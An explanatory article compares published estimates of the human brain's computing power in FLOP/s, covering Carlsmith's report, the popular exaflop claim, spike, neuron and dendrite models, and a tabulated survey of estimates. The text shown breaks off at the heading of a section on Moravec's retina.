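# Comparing the computing power of the human brain with that of supercomputers and AI data centres

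## What is counted when a brain and a computer are compared?

Scientists and engineers who compare the human brain with digital computers most often count how many elementary operations each performs per second. The mathematician John von Neumann tried to estimate this number for the nervous system in 1958, and many others have done so since. Chip designers use such figures as efficiency targets, and AI forecasters use them to guess when hardware might be sufficient for human-level performance. Engineers measure a computer's speed with a timed test. Nobody can time a brain that way, so researchers infer its speed from its anatomy, its energy use or machines that do part of its work. Their estimates range from about 10^12 to more than 10^21 operations per second.

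Popular writing often says that the brain performs 10^18 operations per second, an "exaflop", on about 20 watts of power. Advait Madhavan, who designs brain-inspired circuits, gave this figure in *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices* (2023), a blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where he wrote that the brain "can perform the equivalent of an exaflop". Spalding (2026) repeated the sentence as fact for a general audience in *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power*.

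A reader of the original post asked what "equivalent" meant and how anyone had measured it. Madhavan replied in the comments that the calculations were "back of the envelope". He put published estimates at roughly 10^15 to 10^18, a thousandfold range, and the post had used the top figure.

Other surveys put the range lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and found 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, works with 10^15 to 10^17 and warns that the question has "no canonical answer". The exaflop estimate lies above both ranges. It may still be right, but what it estimates depends on definitions.

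### Operations, rates and precision

A floating-point number is one that a computer stores as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation, so 1,750 becomes 1.75 × 10^3. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Calculating (0.5 × 4) + (2 × 3) takes two multiplications and one addition, or 3 FLOP.

Even here, the count depends partly on convention. Many processors carry out a multiplication and the addition after it as a single step, which is usually counted as two operations. A lecture slide on Netlib, an online library of numerical software, counts a division or a square root as four operations and a logarithm as eight. Such choices hardly matter when the quantities in dispute differ by factors of a thousand.

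A machine that does the small sum once a second runs at 3 FLOP/s. After an hour it has done 10,800 FLOP. The first number is a rate, like a car's speed, and the second is a total, like the distance the car has travelled. Computer scientists use prefixes for large rates: a petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, an exaflop/s is 10^18 and a zettaflop/s is 10^21. A petaflop/s machine takes about 17 minutes to do what an exaflop/s machine does in one second.

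The loose word "flops" can mean either the rate or the total, and a forum post with the title *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* asks writers to give it up for that reason. The confusion does real damage in comparisons with the brain. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, took about 10^19 FLOP to train. In loose usage that is "ten exaflops", and a reader who remembers the exaflop brain may conclude that the training took ten brains' worth of computing. But a total has no size in brains until someone names a length of time. A machine running at one exaflop/s would finish the job in ten seconds, while a petaflop/s machine would need just under three hours. (One common unit, the petaflop/s-day, looks like a rate and is in fact a total: a petaflop/s kept up for 24 hours, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.)

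Precision is the number of bits, or binary digits, that the machine uses to store each number. At 64 bits it keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, and at 16 bits about three. The small sum comes to 8 at both precisions, but the 16-bit machine stores one divided by three as only roughly 0.333. Lower precision lets a chip do more operations for the same energy, two to four times as many with each halving by Sharma's estimate. Engineers write the formats as FP64, FP16, FP8 and so on.

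Precision matters to the exaflop claim because supercomputers' exaflop ratings are based on 64-bit arithmetic, and nobody thinks the brain works to 16 digits. Carlsmith collects estimates of the precision of the brain's signals, most of them between one and seven bits, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. So even if both figures were right, an exaflop/s for the brain and an exaflop/s for a supercomputer would count operations of very different precision.

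FLOP/s also measures only arithmetic speed. If a machine cannot store the necessary data, or cannot move it to the arithmetic units in time, those units sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he had no room to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the wiring at every time step. Carlsmith's estimates assume sensible amounts of memory and communication, so a real machine with the right FLOP/s could still fail if it had too little of either.

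### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. The cell keeps a small voltage across its membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in and the voltage jumps for an instant, producing an electrical pulse called a spike.

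The spike travels down the axon to its tips, each of which almost touches another cell at a junction called a synapse. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross the gap and nudge the receiving cell's voltage up or down. The expected size of the nudge is the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the junction, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes. Brains also signal in other ways, including by gases that diffuse through tissue and by direct electrical contacts between cells. People who estimate the brain's computing power disagree about how many of these a model has to include.

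The human brain is usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons and a roughly equal number of other cells. About 16 billion of the neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argued on statistical grounds that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure and the method behind it, which breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts a sample. The disagreement matters little for a comparison with computers, because the ends of Goriely's range differ by a factor of only 1.6.

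Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. This tenfold uncertainty carries over to any calculation that multiplies by the number of synapses.

### A question in translation

None of the processes described here is a floating-point operation. A synapse does not store a number as digits and an exponent, and a neuron near its threshold is not dividing one number by another. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) raises this objection to FLOP/s figures for nervous systems, calling it "at least not trivial, or at worst a mismeasurement" to assign one.

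The complaint is fair against anyone who thinks the brain literally performs an exaflop/s. It applies less to Carlsmith, who doesn't assume that the brain does anything resembling a FLOP. He asks how many FLOP/s a digital computer would need to do what a brain does. This is a question about computers, with the brain as evidence, and every figure for the brain's FLOP/s is an answer to a question of this kind.

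One could avoid the translation by counting the brain's own operations, but it is difficult to decide what qualifies as an operation. *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms* proposes counting certain fat molecules in the cell membrane, on the grounds that they act as switches. It estimates 10^14 computing units per cell, each performing at least one operation per second. Across 86 billion neurons, that would be nearly 10^25 operations per second, about ten million times the exaflop figure.

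The calculation behind that number assumes far too much membrane, 2,000 square millimetres per cell. A membrane is about 5 nanometres thick, so the membranes of 86 billion such cells would fill some 860 litres, while a whole brain occupies about a litre and a half. Reducing the count by a factor of a thousand would still leave 10^22, far above any estimate based on synapses, and the whole of that gap comes from the decision to count molecules. Carlsmith objects to the method itself, because an operation is whatever step the analyst chooses to treat as basic. A count therefore means little without a reason for that choice and some idea of how many FLOP it would take to reproduce each step.

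### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith explains the problem with a bridge. Suppose a steel bridge crosses the local river and someone asks how many bricks are equivalent to it. People do build bridges out of bricks, so the question isn't silly, but it has no answer until the asker says what the bricks are supposed to achieve. In the same way, he finds four things that people might mean by "the FLOP/s equivalent to the human brain":

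- enough FLOP/s to do the tasks that a brain can do, by any method at all;
- enough to do those tasks in a brain-like way;
- enough for a system that people could actually find, by training or by engineering;
- a figure that rests on some other analogy with built computers, such as the number of operations the brain performs per second.

If only the tasks matter, the brain can be treated as a system that turns inputs into outputs, and whether the machine is conscious is irrelevant. Carlsmith's examples of tasks include reading the description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, and taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*. The minimum number of FLOP/s needed depends on the most efficient possible method for each task, which no one knows.

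Requiring a brain-like method brings the biology back in, but it leaves open how closely a program must copy the brain. A program might copy only the division of labour between the two hemispheres, or it might model every channel in every membrane. Carlsmith could find no stopping point that wasn't arbitrary, and he shows that the same problem arises with a machine we understand completely, the MOS 6502, an old microprocessor that can run the video game Donkey Kong. The number of FLOP/s needed to play Donkey Kong the way the 6502 does depends on whether one imitates its transistors, its logic gates or only its overall architecture.

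Carlsmith also applies a test suggested by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A good definition, applied to a chip of known speed, should give that speed. Nvidia's V100, a processor widely used for AI at the time, performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Simulating each of its transistors would take vastly more, so a definition that required this much detail would greatly overstate the chip's speed.

The most useful number for a forecaster would be the FLOP/s of the first human-built systems that can do the tasks. That number depends on how findable such systems are, and so on training methods, data and the course of research. Measurements of the brain provide little information about any of these.

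The most promising analogy with built computers involves a hypothetical programmer of unlimited skill. A device's computing power is then the number of FLOP/s an ordinary computer would need for the most demanding useful task this programmer could get the device to perform. For a V100 this gives 10^14 FLOP/s, as it should. Applying the same measure to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming. Teaching a person through speech and books presumably counts, but resetting their synapses one at a time might be closer to building a different device.

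The exaflop claim is ambiguous between these meanings. When Madhavan had to explain it, he pointed to an Oxford report on brain emulation, which means reproducing a brain's workings in software, so his source was about brain-like models. Readers who see the claim alone will more likely think it means that the brain performs 10^18 calculations every second, or that a computer needs an exaflop/s to be as clever as a person. Neither conclusion follows from an estimate of the computing power an emulation would need.

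### Enough and required

Suppose the old bridge in Carlsmith's analogy were made of brick after all, and someone counted 100,000 bricks in it. The minimum number of bricks needed to cross the river couldn't be higher than that, but it might be much lower, because another design might use fewer. The brain is likewise one successful design, so a sound estimate of the FLOP/s needed to reproduce its work sets an upper limit on the minimum. It gives hardly any information about how far below that limit the minimum is.

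For some tasks, the minimum computation needed is far below what a brain uses. A person takes a minute or more to multiply two eight-digit numbers on paper, while a processor does it in one operation. But a machine meant to match the brain on every task must also do what the brain does best. Christiano expects that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum is not far below what the brain uses, and brain-based estimates are close to what such a machine would need. Carlsmith reports this view but did not investigate it.

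His conclusions keep the two ideas separate. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create", and he gives less than one chance in ten that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Neither estimate sets a lower limit on the computing power required.

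## How are estimates built from neurons and synapses?

Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from a count of biological events and the number of FLOP needed to simulate each one. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. Choosing the events is the hard part, because a neuron contains far more processes than any practical program could track. Carlsmith considers only signals between cells, an approach he took from the AI researcher Dario Amodei. What happens inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only by changing the signals the neuron sends out. A program that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones could therefore replace the neuron without simulating most of its chemistry.

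His total covers ordinary signalling between neurons, learning, and other signals such as those from glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Most of the arithmetic concerns ordinary signalling, which includes a spike's effect at a synapse and how the many spikes a neuron receives lead it to fire.

### Spikes at synapses

For synapses, the whole estimate is one multiplication:

synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

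Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high values gives 10^17 FLOP/s. The synapse range is the usual anatomical estimate, but the firing rate and the FLOP per spike are more debatable.

Recordings from living brains usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second, though some cells in slices of human cortex have averaged more than 300 spikes a second at their maximum. The experts Carlsmith interviewed tended to assume an average of 1 to 10. Carlsmith uses a lower figure because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy each spike uses and how many spikes the cortex's energy supply could support, which gave an average of 0.16 per neuron per second. Choosing every parameter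 to underestimate the energy used raised this only to 0.94. He calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 a second would use more than the whole body.

Electrode recordings may also overstate the average firing rate, because active neurons are easier to detect than quiet ones. By one estimate, over 90% of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers may overlook them. Lennie's budget covers only the cortex, however, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of the brain.

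Because the firing rate is a plain multiplier, any mistake in it passes straight through to the answer:

| Average spikes per second | Spikes through synapses per second | FLOP/s at 1 to 100 FLOP per spike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| 1 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| 10 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 10^15 to 10^18 |
| 100 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^16 to 10^19 |

The top of the range reaches an exaflop/s at 10 spikes a second. Carlsmith thinks this rate is possible, though Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Carlsmith thinks 100 spikes a second is too high, but several well-known estimates use rates of about that size. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 100 spikes a second and five bits per signal, and reached about 10^17 operations a second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations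 a second to get 2 × 10^16. Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16. Robert Freitas reached a much lower figure in 1996. He assumed only 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, counted bits and divided by 64 to get roughly 10^12.

These authors differ mainly in the numbers they put into the same formula. Carlsmith points out that their agreement on the formula is poor evidence for it, because if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong approach, they are all wrong.

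The lower figure is one FLOP per spike, because a program can reproduce a spike's effect with a single addition of the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks usually need a multiplication as well, because they scale each input, a graded number, by a weight. But that number corresponds roughly to a firing rate, which takes a neuron several spikes to convey, so the comparison gives no reason to count more than one FLOP per spike.

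Real synapses are more complicated than this, partly because they are unreliable. The chance that a spike releases any transmitter at a given site varies from below 10% to above 90%. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the project, expects that a program could imitate this with random numbers and little computation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter thinks it is an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

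The voltage change also takes time. Channels in the receiving membrane open and then close over several milliseconds, so the voltage follows a curve rather than a step, and the curve's shape can affect when the next spike occurs. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, allowed 40 FLOP for a 20-millisecond response. Carlsmith's upper estimate of 100 FLOP covers that and adds a safety margin for processes he may have missed, though he does not derive the margin from any measurement.

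### The decision to fire

Neurons' own calculations can matter to an estimate, even though a brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. Simulations commonly recalculate each neuron's voltage at least 1,000 times a second, far more often than a spike crosses any one of its synapses, and this cancels out most of the difference in numbers. If a program updated each neuron only as often as a spike crosses one of its synapses, the neurons' calculations would be too small to matter.

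The computation needed for each recalculation depends on the model. In an integrate-and-fire model, the neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the accumulated voltage through leakage, fires when it crosses a threshold and then resets. According to Eugene Izhikevich, such models need 5 to 13 FLOP per simulated millisecond, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons, the usual count rounded up, would need 5 × 10^14 to 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

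The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic neuroscience model from the 1950s, uses differential equations to describe how ions flow through different kinds of channel. Izhikevich's figure is 120 FLOP to simulate one neuron for a tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, slightly more than Carlsmith's highest figure for all the synapses.

Nobody knows which neuron model is good enough. Simple models predict fairly well when real neurons fire. In experiments collected by one review, they captured 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and did better for some other cell types. However, the experimenters used cells in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. It is also hard to say how accurate a prediction needs to be, because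 nobody knows what the neuron contributes to a task. Carlsmith compares this to predicting the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

More realistic neuron models don't always need more computation. Izhikevich found that the simplest integrate-and-fire models fail to reproduce some common behaviour, such as the way many neurons fire less often as a constant input continues. His two-equation model reproduces this behaviour and takes 13 FLOP to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity.

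Circuits whose function is known provide a little evidence about how much biological detail a program must copy. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons generate the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. Researchers have reproduced these rhythms with Hodgkin-Huxley-type models and found that very different settings for the cells and synapses produce almost the same rhythm. This suggests that a program need not copy every detail precisely. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, cautions that most models fail to reproduce its smooth transitions between modes of operation.

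Carlsmith guesses that running a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron would be more than enough. Christiano suggests that a program could recalculate less often by collecting the inputs over a stretch of time and then working out all the output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar counts the Hodgkin-Huxley computation only when a neuron fires, at 1,200 FLOP per spike. At one spike a second per neuron, this reduces the total from 1.2 × 10^17 to about 10^14 FLOP/s. But some simulations of large integrate-and-fire networks get the synchrony between neurons wrong unless they use steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, which would multiply the FLOP/s needed for firing decisions by 1,000.

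### Learning, glia and neuromodulators

The estimate so far leaves out learning and any signals between neurons other than spikes. Carlsmith finds it plausible that learning would fit within the same 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and that the other signals, however important, would take little computation by comparison.

Learning adds little computation if synaptic weights change only when spikes arrive. If each change takes as many operations as the spike's ordinary effect, the computation for synapses doubles, which hardly matters in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. Sarpeshkar included learning in his estimate of 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which he presented as a lower bound. Learning would require much more computation if weights also drifted between spikes in ways that mattered, because a program would then have to keep recalculating every synapse. Biologists don't know enough about how synapses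 change to rule this out. For example, researchers can reliably make synapses in a dish change according to the precise timing of spikes, but direct evidence that this happens in a living brain is limited.

Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so if each one needed as much computation as an integrate-and-fire neuron, they would add about 10^15 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's range. Neuromodulators are chemicals that influence whole groups of neurons, so a program could represent each influence with a few numbers shared by the whole group. Current can flow through direct electrical contacts between neurons all the time, so the computation they require is harder to treat as occasional. Ten such contacts per neuron, at one FLOP per millisecond each, would add only another 10^15 FLOP/s.

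These estimates depend on the missing processes being simple, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the importance of glia, neuromodulators and direct electrical contacts as still poorly understood. It adds that most current brain models leave out neuromodulation and that researchers have few recordings of it. Sharma thinks that including dendrites, neuromodulators and glia raises the estimate by orders of magnitude, but he gives no calculation.

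What neuroscientists include in their models also depends partly on what they can measure. They can measure a neuron's voltage well, so their theories centre on voltage. They can measure how ion channels change with experience only poorly, and Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that this is why the field neglects the subject. A process's absence from successful models is therefore weak evidence that the brain doesn't need it.

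But a process can be essential and still take few operations to imitate. If glia turned out to be vital to memory, for example, the mechanistic estimate would rise only if imitating them took a great many operations. The doubts show that the estimate might be too low, but not by how much.

### Where the exaflop comes from

Some programs update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. Updating 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second, at one FLOP per update, requires 10^18 FLOP/s, or one exaflop/s.

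Counting only the spikes gives 10^15 FLOP/s, assuming the same number of synapses, the same number of FLOPs per update and an average of one spike a second. The extra factor of 1,000 in the other estimate comes entirely from the program, which updates every synapse each millisecond, although no spike has arrived in 999 of every 1,000 updates. Shorter intervals raise the estimate further, to 10^19 FLOP/s at a tenth of a millisecond.

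Whether those updates are needed depends on the model. If a synapse has a fixed weight and is idle, the program could skip it. If its channels are still closing after an earlier spike, or its weight is slowly changing, it may need an update. Carlsmith treats skipping idle synapses as an engineering problem. AI chips have a similar problem because they often waste computation on multiplying by zero, which some newer designs try to avoid.

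The figure of 10^18 FLOP/s commonly comes from three sources, which agree less than the shared number suggests. One is *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the Oxford roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that Madhavan cited. It gives 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith notes that this doesn't fit the method used for the roadmap's other figures, which multiplies the number of parts by the FLOP per part and the steps per second. With 10^15 parts, 10 FLOP per part and 1,000 steps per second, the result should be 10^19 FLOP/s.

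In 2009, Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would require more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Their simulator updated neurons at every time step but processed a synapse only when a spike arrived, so they cannot have reached this figure by updating 10^15 synapses 1,000 times a second. A magazine reported that one of the team, Dharmendra Modha, gave a much lower figure of 4 × 10^16 operations a second for a computer comparable to the brain. Carlsmith could not establish how Modha had calculated it.

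The neuroscientist Henry Markram also spoke of roughly an exaflop, for a very detailed simulation. In a 2018 talk he gave a figure more than a hundred billion times larger, 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, for simulating the brain's molecules in real time. So the three sources were describing different models, and at least two of them must have reached 10^18 by different methods.

Sandberg and Bostrom's exaflop/s is one entry in a list of what it would cost to emulate the brain at different levels of detail:

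| What the program reproduces | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| Detailed electrical behaviour of cells ("electrophysiology") | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells ("metabolome") | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The range covers 28 orders of magnitude. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a survey of published estimates, participants at the workshop behind the roadmap chose the three levels from spiking neurons to the metabolome as the most plausible. The poll was informal, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of neuroscientists. Still, anyone who takes the exaflop figure from the roadmap is using the lowest of the three estimates its participants favoured, and the highest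 is ten million times larger.

### How much do dendrites compute?

Simpler neuron models treat a cell as a single point where all its inputs meet, but a real neuron's branching dendrites do some processing of their own. Inputs that arrive close together in time and place can have a greater combined effect than the same inputs spread across the dendrites. Dendrites can also produce local spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. Carlsmith considers dendritic processing probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation is needed to determine when a neuron fires.

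The most striking evidence that simulating a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, whose work Carlsmith read as an unpublished 2020 manuscript. They started with a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the modelled neuron would fire in response to random activity at its synapses. The smaller networks they tried failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded, and it also accounted for about 95% of the variation in the modelled neuron's voltage.

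Carlsmith estimates the computation this network needs by counting its multiplications. The first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps in each of 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications. The six later layers take another 3.4 million. He rounds the total to 10 million per simulated millisecond and counts one addition for each multiplication, which gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2,000 exaflop/s.

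NMDA receptors seem to cause most of the difficulty in imitating a neuron. Their channels stay open for a relatively long time, and how much current they pass depends on the local voltage. When Beniaguev's team removed these currents from the modelled neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate it.

A neuron that takes a seven-layer network to imitate does not necessarily do as much computing as that network. Nobody could run a supercomputer's programs on a hurricane, even though a supercomputer can predict one. Beniaguev's team proposed a direct test: teaching a living neuron to do something that such a network can do, like recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

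Amodei's objection is about the shape of the tree. In many models of dendrites, a branch adds up the inputs that arrive on it and then applies some non-linear function to the sum, meaning one whose output isn't simply proportional to its input. Each input belongs to one branch, so there cannot be more such branches than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP per addition and 10 per non-linear function:

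- If all the inputs go straight to the cell body, the cost is 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP.
- If they first go to ten branches with 100 inputs each, the branches cost 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP. The cell body then adds up the ten results and applies its own function for another 20, which brings the total to 1,120.

The branches let the neuron behave in more interesting ways but increase the computation by only 11%. Even in the extreme case of one branch per input, they would add only about eleven times the original amount. This argument assumes that each input feeds only one branch, whereas Beniaguev's network sends every input to all 128 channels of its first layer, which accounts for more than half of its arithmetic. If Amodei is right about dendrites, much of the network's computation comes from connections that a real neuron doesn't have.

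As Carlsmith points out, the example counts computation for all 1,000 inputs at every time step, while his main estimate counts it only for spikes. At one spike a second per input, the neuron receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If 100 branches each had to recalculate a 10-FLOP function every millisecond, they would need 1,000 FLOP in the same time. Across 10^11 neurons this is 10^17 FLOP/s, and with 1,000 branches per neuron it is again an exaflop/s. The tree argument is therefore stronger evidence against the very high figures than for the low ones.

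Experts disagreed about how many branches a model needs. Several whom Carlsmith interviewed thought a handful of subunits would probably be enough, and some published models support this view. One team predicted over 90% of the voltage of a modelled pyramidal cell by adding up the inputs and applying a single non-linear function to the sum. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann wasn't persuaded that this kind of argument is conclusive.

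Beniaguev's team had said that a smaller network might do the same job, and published their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). Their model has a small set of memory values that fade at different speeds, and it uses a network with one hidden layer to update them from the new inputs every millisecond. About 20 memory values were enough to follow the neuron closely. The earlier network had no such memory and had to process a window of past activity at every step.

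Beniaguev's network has about 10 million trainable parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The new model reached the same standard of spike prediction with about 53,000. A second version, which first adds up neighbouring inputs in branches, needed 8,000. Its layout is close to the one Amodei described.

A parameter count can be roughly converted to FLOP/s by assuming that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per millisecond. Under this assumption, 10 million parameters require 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's figure for Beniaguev's network. The 53,000-parameter model requires about 10^8 FLOP/s and the branched version 1.6 × 10^7. For 10^11 neurons, the totals are 10^19 and 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

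The estimate fell by a factor of about 1,000 because the network design changed, not because anyone had learned more about neurons. A better design might lower it again, so all these figures are upper limits on the computation needed to imitate this cell. Dendrites still matter, however. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer that combines inputs non-linearly, their model's predictions became much worse. The reduced estimate of 1.6 × 10^18 is still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

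Part of that remaining gap comes from multiplying by 10^11, which treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, although about four in five of the brain's neurons lie outside the cortex. For the 16 billion cortical neurons alone, the branched version would need about 2.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The networks also had to match the timing of individual spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that only the average spike rate matters in many parts of the brain, and if so, imitating those parts would take less computation. The estimate could also be too low, because the networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, and living neurons may do things that the model leaves out.

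### A recent estimate above an exaflop

A newer calculation seems to support the exaflop figure or a higher one. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) propose that small groups of neurons store information as repeating patterns of spikes. They use this theory to estimate the brain's computing power in two ways. One gives 86 petaflop/s to 1.72 exaflop/s, and the other gives 6.24 exaflop/s.

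For the lower range, they multiply 86 billion neurons by the number of FLOP per spike and by the firing rate. A neuron adds up its inputs to produce each spike, so they count about one FLOP per synapse, or 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike. This is close to Carlsmith's lower figure. The difference is in the firing rate, which they set at 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second for every neuron in the brain at once. That is the maximum rate, reached only if a neuron fires again as soon as it recovers from the previous spike.

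No brain could do this for long, since by Lennie's calculation an average of 1.8 spikes a second would already exceed its energy supply. Ma and Guo cite Lennie's paper, but only for the power the brain uses for computing and communication. With Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, their formula gives between 8.6 × 10^12 and 8.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's own result at one FLOP per spike.

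The figure of 6.24 exaflop/s comes from an estimate of the brain's memory, 7.5 × 10^18 bytes. Ma and Guo assume that the brain goes through all of this stored information every 50 milliseconds. They count one FLOP for every 192 bits, enough for two 64-bit inputs and one 64-bit output.

That store depends on the extraordinary assumption that neurons can distinguish moments as close together as the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which Ma and Guo describe as the physical limit. The more finely a neuron can distinguish moments, the more information the timing of a spike can carry. Over 20 milliseconds, a spike timed to the Planck limit could carry about 138 bits, compared with just over four if the brain can tell spikes apart only to the nearest millisecond. Ma and Guo concede that the real biological limit is unknown and suggest it may lie between attoseconds (10^-18 seconds) and picoseconds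 (10^-12 seconds), which would still be at least a billion times finer than a millisecond.

They also give a more cautious estimate of the brain's memory, 8.24 × 10^15 bytes, which assumes a simpler arrangement of neurons but still uses the Planck time. Putting this estimate into the same formula gives about 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so that one change lowers the result from several exaflop/s to several petaflop/s. Neither calculation is good evidence that the brain needs an exaflop/s.

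### The estimates side by side

The results below differ mainly because their authors counted different things and used different rates. Several authors used "operations" or "calculations" without saying how many FLOP each one represents, so the values in the last column are only roughly comparable.

| Author | Unit counted | Main assumptions | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, 1996 | Bits arriving at synapses | 10^10 neurons, 1,000 synapses each, 10 spikes a second, 64 bits per operation | About 10^12 |
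| Merkle, 1989 | Spike through a synapse | 10^15 synapses, 10 spikes a second | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculation at a connection | 10^14 connections, 200 calculations a second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Bits arriving at synapses | 5 × 10^14 synapses, 100 spikes a second, 5 bits per spike | About 10^17 |
| Carlsmith | Spike through a synapse | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, 1 to 100 FLOP each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
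| Izhikevich's costs, scaled up by Carlsmith | Time step of a neuron | 10^11 neurons; integrate-and-fire or Hodgkin-Huxley model | About 10^15 or 10^17 |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | Spikes, with learning and firing decisions | At least 40 FLOP for each synaptic response | At least 6 × 10^16 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Parts of the brain at a chosen level of detail | From populations of neurons to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43; 10^18 for spiking neurons |
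| Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2009 | Time steps at neurons, spikes at synapses | Whole human brain in real time | More than 10^18 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | Time step of a seven-layer network | Every neuron costs as much as one large pyramidal cell | 2 × 10^21 |
| Spieler and colleagues, scaled up in the same way | Time step of a small network with memory | As above, with two FLOP per parameter per millisecond | 1.6 × 10^18 to 10^19 |
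| Ma and Guo, from spikes | Spike fired by a neuron | Every neuron at 1,000 to 2,000 spikes a second | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 |
| Ma and Guo, from memory | Bits read or written | Spike timing exact to the Planck time, all memory used every 50 milliseconds | 6.24 × 10^18 |

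## What do estimates from function, energy and communication add?

Every estimate built from neurons and synapses depends on which biological details researchers choose to count. Researchers have tried to avoid that choice by comparing part of the brain with a machine that does a similar job, calculating how much computing the brain's energy could power, and measuring how much information neurons pass to one another. These methods need fewer assumptions about what happens inside a neuron, but they introduce others that can be just as hard to check.

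### Moravec's retina

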